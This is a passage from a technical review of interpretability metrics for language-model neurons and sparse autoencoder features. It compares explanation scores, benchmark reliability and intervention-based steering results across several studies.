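| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, fuzzing's small lead over simulation and detection could be chance, but the gap between those three metrics and the other two, embedding and surprisal, is too large to be. Embedding and surprisal correlate with each other more strongly than any other pair of metrics, but they correlate poorly with human judgments. Two metrics can therefore correlate because they measure the same unintended property, which here may be similarity of topic.

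The human ratings also fit the sequence. They correlate most strongly with fuzzing and about equally with its two neighbours, simulation and detection, so people may also be judging a mixture of tokens and context. If simulation and detection correlate at 0.44 in this smaller sample as well, their average would correlate with the human ratings at 0.70, which matches the correlation for fuzzing within the margin of error. Fuzzing may therefore track the human ratings well simply because it combines the two.

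These ratings are a weak standard for choosing a metric. The top of the scale refers to tokens, which favours metrics that also refer to tokens. Each rating also measures how well an explanation fits one passage, so a very broad explanation could get high ratings on every passage where the feature is active. People could notice that it is too broad only if they also saw passages where the feature is inactive.

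### What a high simulation score predicts

In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues compared simulation scores with clarity, responsiveness and purity, using Transluce's published explanations for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They took a random sample from one layer and compared the average neuron with the top 10% by simulation score. The top group scored only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

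The graph of these results doesn't give correlations, but the size of the gain helps us estimate them. If simulation correlated with clarity at 0.5 and both were roughly normally distributed, the top 10% on simulation would average almost 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on clarity. A gain that large would hardly look marginal, so the correlation is probably well below 0.5. The correlation between simulation and purity may even be negative.

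The scores diverge for one of the neurons. Transluce explains it as active on names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and this explanation has a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate the neuron, so clarity and responsiveness are also high. But the neuron is also active on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code. Most of the passages that activate it strongly do not contain these names, so purity is close to zero. Puri and colleagues generated an explanation about the word "is", which has lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity.

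The result may differ for SAE features, for two reasons. First, individual neurons are more often polysemantic than SAE features, so a partly correct explanation of a neuron is more likely to lose purity. Second, Transluce trained its explainer on explanations with high simulation scores, and Puri and colleagues suspect that this training improved clarity at the expense of the other properties. Selecting for a metric tends to weaken its relationship with what it was meant to indicate, so the correlation may be higher for explanations that nobody has optimised.

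The metrics also conflict on whether SAE features are easier to explain than neurons. For one layer of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, average clarity was 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for SAE features, but SAE features scored higher on responsiveness (0.78 to 0.74) and purity (0.69 to 0.61). Puri and colleagues trace the low clarity to a group of SAE features whose explanations are nearly right. For example, one feature's explanation mentions the token "self" in object-oriented programming. The feature scores 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity, but it is active on only some instances of "self", and passages written from the explanation often fail to activate it.

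Clarity also differs from the other scores in a second set of results. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a small formal language for explanations instead of ordinary sentences. For example, the pattern for a feature for times followed by "p.m." has a slot for any time, followed by the literal text "p.m.". The paper compares these patterns with sentences from two standard prompts, one based on OpenAI's 2023 work and the other on work by Paulo and colleagues. The averages below cover 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B, taken from an SAE with about 65,000 features per layer.

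| Explanations | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, OpenAI's prompt | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Sentences, prompt based on Paulo and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Semantic regexes | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The formal patterns rank first on clarity by a narrow margin and last on purity by a wide one. Someone who evaluated the three methods with a single metric could recommend or reject the patterns, depending on the metric.

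Boggust and colleagues repeated the comparison on SAEs with about 16,000 features. Clarity was 0.09 to 0.14 lower than on the smaller SAEs for all three kinds of explanation, while no other input-side score changed by more than 0.03. Features in a larger SAE tend to be more specific. A slightly too general explanation still distinguishes activating passages from random ones, but it is less useful for writing a passage that activates the feature. Clarity therefore seems to measure a kind of precision that the other scores mostly do not, at least when the comparison passages are random.

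In a user study, 24 people who work with language models read explanations of GPT-2 features, then wrote phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not. On 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the formal patterns as with the sentences from the prompt based on Paulo and colleagues, although the sentences had higher average detection, fuzzing and purity scores for GPT-2. Clarity, the metric most like the task, was nearly equal for the two, at 0.68 and 0.70. The study is small, and Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both explanations were accurate, so it provides little evidence about bad explanations.

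### Metrics for whole autoencoders

Researchers who develop SAEs usually want to compare one SAE with another, and many use the SAEBench suite of automated tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics:

- **Autointerp** is a detection-style score, averaged over 1,000 features and their generated explanations.
- **Sparse probing** measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a text's language, from the activations of only k features.
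- **Sae-probes** is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing some features can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the N features most associated with gender.
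- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the N features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the recognition of other categories stays intact.

Only autointerp scores explanations. The other metrics measure how neatly the SAE separates concepts, which might make its features easier to explain but is a different property from explainability.

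To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE had about 65,000 features and came from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results, with the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher could trust after one run on each. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation s, from the formula

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2

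where t = 2.78 is the value for 95% confidence when the estimate of s comes from five runs. The last column compares the spread among four very different SAEs with the fluctuation of a single SAE's score from one training checkpoint to the next.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
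| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 5.4–6.6 (all k) |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 (N up to 20) |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 1.1–1.6 |

Autointerp is precise because it averages over many features. Using the same 1,000 features in every run halved its standard deviation, to 0.002, so most of the noise came from the choice of features and not from the language models. But a precise score is of limited use if SAEs barely differ on it. Autointerp has a ratio of 1.8, and at that level Chanin considers a choice between two of these SAEs from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip. The ratio for the SAE's reconstruction error is 14.2.

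RAVEL's low noise is partly misleading. Its combined score averages two components, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. Each component has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, about twenty times that of the combined score, so their errors must nearly cancel.

### Agreement depends on which autoencoders are compared

Chanin then examined whether the metrics rank SAEs in the same order, using two sets of four SAEs. The SAEs in the first set differed in architecture and in the number of features active per token. Those in the second set shared an architecture and differed only in one training setting. Chanin excluded metrics that varied less between SAEs than they fluctuated during training. The Spearman correlation between the remaining metrics, averaged over all pairs, was 0.44 in the first set and 0.08 in the second. In the second set, even sparse probing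 with k = 1 and sparse probing with k = 10 were negatively correlated, at −0.4.

Both averages come from only four SAEs. Two random rankings of four items have a 38% chance of correlating at 0.4 or more. Averaging over hundreds of pairs of metrics reduces this noise less than it would if the pairs were independent, because every pair uses the same four SAEs and many of the metrics are the same test with a different k or N. The 0.44 in particular could be quite different with another four SAEs.

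The 0.08 is not evidence of discriminant validity either, because the SAEs in the second set hardly differ in quality and noise therefore determines much of their ranking. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem with units that vary little. To measure the noise, Chanin trained each of the four versions three times with different random seeds. The version of the SAE explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 metrics. Four of these measured reconstruction or how many features are ever active, and the other three were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. For autointerp, the version explained 16% of the variance, the training seed 11% and the checkpoint 72%. Some of the checkpoint variance is real improvement during training, so 16% is probably too low, but most published comparisons are between SAEs about as similar as these.

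On nine metrics, a different version scored best with each of the three training seeds. If the best version were picked at random for each seed, this would happen on a given metric 38% of the time, so the count adds little to the evidence. It does show that a researcher who trains each version once and reports the best can get a different result depending on the seed.

A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that, with N = 500, both scores fell as Chanin trained the SAEs for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of N = 10. Autointerp, sparse probing and sae-probes scores rose throughout training.

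### Comparison with a known truth

Low agreement between metrics doesn't show which of them is wrong. To find out, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The SAEs covered five architectures and seven levels of sparsity. Because the true features were known, Chanin could measure each SAE's quality directly, as the average similarity between its learned directions and their best-matching true directions.

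The table shows how strongly three of the metrics correlated with this true quality. Some tests used features common enough for the SAEs to learn. As a control, others used rarer features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn. A valid metric should not correlate with quality in these control tests.

| Metric | Features the SAE can learn | Features it has no room for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
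| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, N = 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | not testable |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | not testable |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, and its correlation with quality rises to 0.87 for concepts that combine two or three features. Its main weakness is that nearly every SAE gets above 0.99 on the single-feature test, so the test can barely distinguish good SAEs from better ones. TPP fails both the convergent and discriminant checks, because it correlates with quality weakly or not at all where it should, and more strongly where it shouldn't. SCR looks valid at N = 10 but becomes misleading at N = 500. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but these figures are very uncertain because each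 variant had only five trained SAEs.

Chanin also measured true quality by whether each learned feature is active exactly when its true counterpart is. On the single-feature test with k = 16, sparse probing correlated at −0.22 with this measure and at 0.49 with the match in direction. As SAEs use more features per token, their directions stay accurate, but in most architectures their features become active too often. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, which is reasonable for an audit. But because the two measures can disagree, "SAE quality" is more than one property even when the true features are fully known.

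This test could not include autointerp, because artificial features have no meaning in natural language. Autointerp, the only SAEBench metric that scores explanations, has therefore not been compared with a known truth. The only evidence for its validity is that its scores are repeatable and improve with training.

Chanin tested autointerp on deliberately damaged SAEs. In one, the encoder was intact but the decoder directions were shuffled, so each feature was active on the right texts but pointed in the wrong direction. Autointerp was 0.790 before and after. Sparse probing and sae-probes were also unaffected, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. This divides the six metrics into three that depend only on what activates a feature and three that also depend on what the feature does to the model's activations. The result is clearer evidence than either average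 correlation that the two groups measure distinct properties, because only the decoder was damaged.

### CE-Bench and the effect of tuning

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, report a stronger correlation between two whole-SAE metrics. Their benchmark needs no language model as a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories, each pair describing a subject and its opposite, such as a powerful computer and a useless machine. For each pair, the contrastive score is the largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two stories. The independence score is the largest deviation of any feature from its average over the whole dataset. The final score is

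contrastive score + independence score − α × sparsity

where sparsity stands for a measure that is higher when more features are active. On 48 SAEs, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability score, and the two metrics put 77% of all pairs of SAEs in the same order.

Gulko and colleagues chose α = 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on the same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. They also tried three ways of combining the features' scores and kept the one that agreed best with SAEBench. Some of the 0.71 therefore comes from tuning, and the correlation would probably be lower on SAEs that weren't used for tuning. They had 45 more SAEs, but no published SAEBench scores for them.

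The sparsity term can be computed without any stories. If SAEs with fewer active features score higher on both benchmarks, the benchmarks will agree even if the stories contribute nothing. Gulko and colleagues do not report the correlation between sparsity alone and SAEBench, which would show how much the stories add.

CE-Bench and *FADE* also give conflicting results on SAE size. CE-Bench scores rise as SAEs grow from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and Gulko and colleagues take this as evidence that larger SAEs separate concepts better. Paulo and colleagues also found higher scores for larger SAEs, whereas Puri and colleagues found lower clarity, responsiveness and purity. Part of the rise in CE-Bench scores may occur because the benchmark takes the maximum over all features. The maximum of 65,000 numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of 4,000, even if the typical feature is no easier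 to understand.

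## Comparing explanation scores with the effects of interventions

When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, each feature still activated on the same texts but no longer had its normal effect on the model, and the detection-style score did not change. An input-side score therefore can't guarantee anything about effects. It could still predict them in practice if features with clear triggers in undamaged SAEs usually have clear effects too. Several studies since 2023 have compared input-side scores with effects, and most found a weak relationship or none.

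### An early test on neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the explanations that OpenAI had published earlier that year. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

The observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that their explanations covered (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it was not active on days that did not follow "on".

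The F1 scores correlated at −0.1 with the simulation scores, although both are input-side measures and should converge. One likely reason is that every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and correlations shrink when scores vary so little. Another is that the simulation test is small. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the precision is 0.5, but the simulation score can be perfect because ten test passages will rarely include "2001".

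The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron in the way the explanation implies. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, it works like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. The model should answer 2001.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", to which it should answer 2024.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
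4. Check the answer. If it is now 2001, the neuron carries the year that the model uses. If it is still 2024, the neuron does not.

Researchers call swapping neuron activations between prompts an interchange intervention. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs of prompts for each task, on subjects such as verb tense and capital cities. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they also swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by their explanations and scores did about as well as random groups. The main exception was numbers.

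Groups of neurons chosen by their activity on the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Like the explanations, this measure concerns what triggers a neuron, so the explanations' poor result doesn't show that triggers and effects are unrelated. A swap can only matter if the neuron's activation differs between the two prompts, so activity on the relevant words is nearly a precondition for an effect. The explanations missed half of the activating text and were probably too inaccurate to identify the right neurons.

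### Fuzzing scores and intervention scores

Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAE features. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, they found a slight negative relationship between fuzzing and intervention scores, which they show in a scatter plot without giving a coefficient. Early layers showed little correlation because nearly all their intervention scores were low. Layer 41, the last layer, also showed little correlation, for unclear reasons.

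The researchers had expected some features to have low fuzzing scores because their effects are easier to describe than their triggers. The result fits that idea, but it doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects, because the two scores were for different explanations of the same feature. The explanations also came from different models, Llama 3.1 70B for fuzzing and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B for intervention scoring.

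Suppose a feature activates on semicolons and promotes legal terms. The explanation "semicolons" would score high on fuzzing, and the explanation "legal terms" would score high on intervention. If every feature were like this one, both scores would always be high, even though "semicolons" doesn't describe the feature's effect. The comparison therefore measures how easy it is to describe what activates a feature and what effect it has.

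Later papers sometimes overstate how general the result is. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as a negative correlation between multiple input-side scores and an intervention score, but the published comparison covers only one input-side score, fuzzing.

### Descriptions written from inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this confound by running an input test and an output test on every description. They compared descriptions based on activating passages, on the tokens that become more likely when researchers amplify the feature, and on a vocabulary projection. The projection multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The result lists the tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. Applying this matrix inside a model is known as the logit lens.

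For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from activating passages passed the judge's three-way output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% for descriptions from token changes and 57% for those from the projection. Guessing would pass 33% of the time. An explanation of what triggers a feature therefore contains some information about the feature's effect, but less than an explanation based on the output.

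Conversely, descriptions that combined the two output-side sources passed the input test for 53% of these features, only 3.5 percentage points below descriptions from activating passages. For other models and kinds of features, the gap between input-based and output-based descriptions was often 15 to 30 points.

To see how the descriptions differed, the researchers compared those from activating passages with those from the projection for 100 features:

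- For 41%, the descriptions were similar.
- For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. In the paper's main illustration of this kind of feature, the triggers are sentences about competition in business and the promoted concept is war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".
- For another 23%, the output side was a more general version of the input side.
- For 13%, the two had no clear relationship.

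This analysis included only descriptions that had passed both tests, which probably raised the share of similar ones.

Knowing what a feature promotes can help find inputs that activate it. The researchers took features that had seemed dead and built prompts from tokens associated with their outputs. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features, but only 9% of those in another part of the model. The researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature, so some may have worked by chance. Still, what activates a feature and what it promotes seem to be related often enough that a correlation of exactly zero between accurate measures of the two would be surprising.

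### Features with high input or output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features directly, without explanations. Steering means altering a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is the increase, when they amplify the feature after the prompt "In my experience,", in

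(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the list's highest-ranked token in the model's prediction, r is that token's rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

They calculated both scores for 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third. Only a few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". When they amplified a layer-22 feature for "hair", which has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

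Both scores use the same list of tokens, and a list of unrelated tokens would lower both. This shared method should make the scores agree more, yet they are rarely both high, which is fairly good evidence that they measure different things. But the input score is narrow, because it measures only whether a feature is active on the tokens it promotes. A feature that is active on cats and promotes "cute" would have an input score of zero, however easy its triggers are to explain. Much of the separation between the two scores is also between layers, so it may reflect depth more than differences among features within a layer.

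Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, while randomly selecting the same number of features made no significant difference. The output score and the outcome agree partly because they depend on the same 20 listed tokens.

AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent check. A language model rates each steered text for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Filtering by output score raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times as high) for features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times as high) in layer 31. The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement relative to the scores AxBench had published for SAEs, not relative to its own unfiltered features.

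Activation patterns can be a poor basis for choosing which features to steer, even when no explanation is involved. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of choosing the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour, and found it suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

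The largest comparison is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), in which Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. They measured interpretability by detection accuracy and steering by AxBench's score, averaging each over 100 features per SAE. For steering, they first chose the best of six strengths on separate prompts, and a judge then checked whether the steered text contained the concept.

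Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two scores as the share of SAE pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than the correlations reported for other metrics. If both scores are normally distributed, a τ of 0.298 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(π × 0.298 / 2) = 0.45, a moderate relationship.

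The table shows the results by group. The last column uses a different outcome, the percentage by which each SAE's steering score rose after the researchers selected features with strong effects.

| Group | SAEs | τ with steering score | τ with gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | −0.23 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
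| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| About 50 active features | 15 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | −0.05 |

The groups are small. If there were no relationship, τ in a group of 15 would fall between about −0.38 and 0.38 in 95% of cases. The negative value for the Gated architecture and most of the differences between architectures could therefore be due to chance. The decline with the number of active features is more convincing because it is fairly steady over six levels.

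Sparsity may explain part of the overall correlation. Among SAEs with the same number of active features, τ averages only 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. If sparser SAEs are both easier to explain and better for steering, the two scores will be correlated across the whole set even if neither property improves the other.

The detection test also changes with sparsity. Each feature is tested on 14 windows of 21 tokens, and ten of the windows are random. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 50 of them active per token, a random window would activate the average feature about 6% of the time if activations were spread evenly. With 820 active features, the figure would be 66%. The true shares are lower because real activations cluster and the test ignores very weak ones. Still, the random windows are mostly negative examples for the sparsest SAEs and are much less reliably negative for the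 densest. This difference could weaken the correlation by itself.

### How selection can lower a correlation

Wang and colleagues next looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature after a neutral prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. Selecting the features with the largest changes, in either direction, raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B.

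After this selection, τ between interpretability and the gain in steering was −0.069 (−0.20 to 0.07). The paper concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features.

Selection can produce a drop like this even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If a researcher keeps only units with high values of one variable, its standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, and a correlation of r becomes

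r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose explanation scores and effect sizes correlate at 0.45 across all features, and the researcher keeps only the 10% with the largest effects. If effect sizes are normally distributed, their standard deviation among the kept features is 0.41 times what it was across all features (u = 0.41), and the correlation drops to 0.20. It drops because the kept features differ less in their effects, so noise accounts for more of the remaining variation, even though the explanations are as informative as before.

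The choice of outcome is a more direct problem in Wang and colleagues' study. If selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second scores higher both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first one's is 200%. If interpretability is positively related to the original score and unrelated to the percentage gain, it will probably still be positively related to the score after selection. The correlation's fall to zero therefore does not show that interpretability and steering performance have become unrelated.

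The interpretability score was still the average for the SAE's original 100 features, even though the selection could have removed most of them. Testing the paper's conclusion would require correlating the interpretability of the selected features with their own steering scores. The gains may also be very noisy, because the researchers tried several selections per SAE, some with only a few features, and kept the best one.

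### Intervention strength and unnatural activations

An effect score depends on how strongly the researcher intervenes on the feature, which differs widely between studies. Huang and colleagues used values that the neuron takes on ordinary prompts. For the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the average KL divergence between the normal and altered predictions at 0.25 and 0.5. They also tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features and got similar results, but the text became more degenerate.

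If features rank differently at different intervention strengths, part of the variation in their scores is method variance from the choice of strength. Two output-side scores that use the same strength will then agree partly because they share this variance, and two that use different strengths may disagree even if both measure effects well. Input-side scores don't have this variance, so it would lower their correlation with effect scores.

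In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of strength matters. They took pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and transferred the values of a small group of features from one sentence to the other to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". They computed these values first with the SAE's encoder and then with a separate fitting procedure, and scaled the second intervention to match the strength of the first.

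The encoder's version switched Llama 3.1 8B's answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the two versions' changes to the activations had the same total size, the other version missed 11 of these switches and made one that the encoder's version did not. When their KL divergences matched instead, the two versions gave the same answer on every input, and the average difference between their effects, measured in log-odds between the two answers, fell from 0.181 to 0.021.

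KL matching has an advantage here because it uses the output that the test measures. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answer words out of the calculation, the average difference rose slightly, to 0.029, and two switches were lost. In a smaller test with "himself" and "herself", matching the size of the change at each token separately gave the closest agreement (0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching), though this comparison had only 24 inputs.

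An intervention can be unrealistic even when strengths are matched. Strongly amplifying a feature can put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, and the output may then reflect how the model breaks down. The repeated "school" from the "primary" feature is probably an example. Interchange interventions avoid extreme values, but they can still create unusual combinations, such as one neuron's value from 2000 with all the others from 2023. Intervening along random directions at the same strength can control for effects that almost any disturbance would cause.

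### Two readings of low agreement

These results can be read as showing that input-side scores fail as measures of understanding. Someone who understands a feature should know both what activates it and what it does, and an explanation that doesn't predict the feature's effects is of little use for editing a model. On this view, a high fuzzing score is a false positive if the intervention score is low.

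On the other reading, triggers and effects are distinct traits, so a low correlation is good discriminant evidence. If a feature activates on cats and promotes "cute", then "cats" is a correct explanation of what activates it. A fuzzing score that penalised this explanation for omitting the effect would be a worse measure of triggers.

On either reading, a fuzzing score alone does not support a claim about effects. The readings differ on whether the score is valid for anything, and more correlations between input-side and output-side scores can't settle that. The comparison still needs a second, independent output-side method, to see whether it agrees with the first. The table gives invented correlations for three possible results.

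| Correlation between | Distinct traits | Invalid input-side scores | Invalid output-side scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input-side scores | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Two output-side scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| An input-side and an output-side score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is the same in every case. Published correlations, such as the 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, make the middle column unlikely, although the same scorer produced both scores. We still don't know whether output-side scores agree with one another. If they don't, their low correlation with input-side scores is not evidence about triggers or understanding.

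Some evidence suggests that output-side scores agree with each other. Arad and colleagues found that AxBench's judge gave better ratings to features with high output scores. Wang and colleagues found the same on all three of their models, where selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71% to 80%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from the vocabulary projection and from token changes were often similar, although only the second method intervenes on the model. But none of these results is a correlation between two output-side scores of the same explanations. Both the selection and the outcome in the steering studies also depend on amplifying features, so an artefact of strong interventions could have produced some of the agreement.

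A better test would score each explanation using two different interventions. The first could be the judge's three-way test on text generated with the feature amplified. The second, which needs no judge, would switch the feature off in passages where it is naturally active and measure whether the continuations predicted by the explanation become less likely. Both would need enough repeats to be reliable, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their own output test as fairly noisy. If the two scores still disagreed, the effect trait might have to be split into what a feature does at ordinary strengths and what it does when amplified far beyond them.

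## Testing whether a score responds to the wrong thing

Two scores can agree because they share a mistake, and correlations alone won't reveal it. Researchers can test for the mistake directly with a negative control. They deliberately corrupt something, such as the explanation, the language model or the SAE's features, and check that the score falls. If it stays high, the score responds to something other than the property it is meant to measure, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

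### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues start by imagining a neuron in an image model that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also fit the explanation. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one.

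| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, although the neuron is inactive on half the animals. "Dog" has perfect precision, although the neuron is also active on the cat. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others.

Two tests extend this idea to real metrics. Both start with correct labels, which mark whether each input fits the right explanation. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding more to random inputs, as if the explanation were too broad. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test. Oikarinen and colleagues ran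 the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Two were borderline, and the other 11 failed at least one test. The table covers the metrics closest to the scores used on language models and gives the share of neurons whose score fell. The "inverse" versions treat the labels as the truth and the neuron's activation as the predictor.

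| Metric | Similar score | Missing labels: real neurons | Missing labels: simulated | Extra labels: real neurons | Extra labels: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Detection, fuzzing | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | Surprisal, embedding | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Simulation | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Inverse AUC | Clarity | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
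| Inverse AUPRC | Purity | 99% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | None in common use | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | None in common use | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most failures happen because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and an explanation matches those 100 plus 100 random others. Half of its matches are wrong, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because the explanation still correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 non-activating passages. A detection test with 100 random non-activating passages would miss the mistake about nine times in ten.

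Detection scores can therefore be high even when precision is very low. If a scorer accepts 90% of the passages that activate this feature and 2% of those that don't, its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.94, but over the whole corpus only about 4% of the passages it accepts would activate the feature. A researcher can convert any detection score this way using the feature's frequency, though 100 non-activating passages are too few to measure a 2% error rate well.

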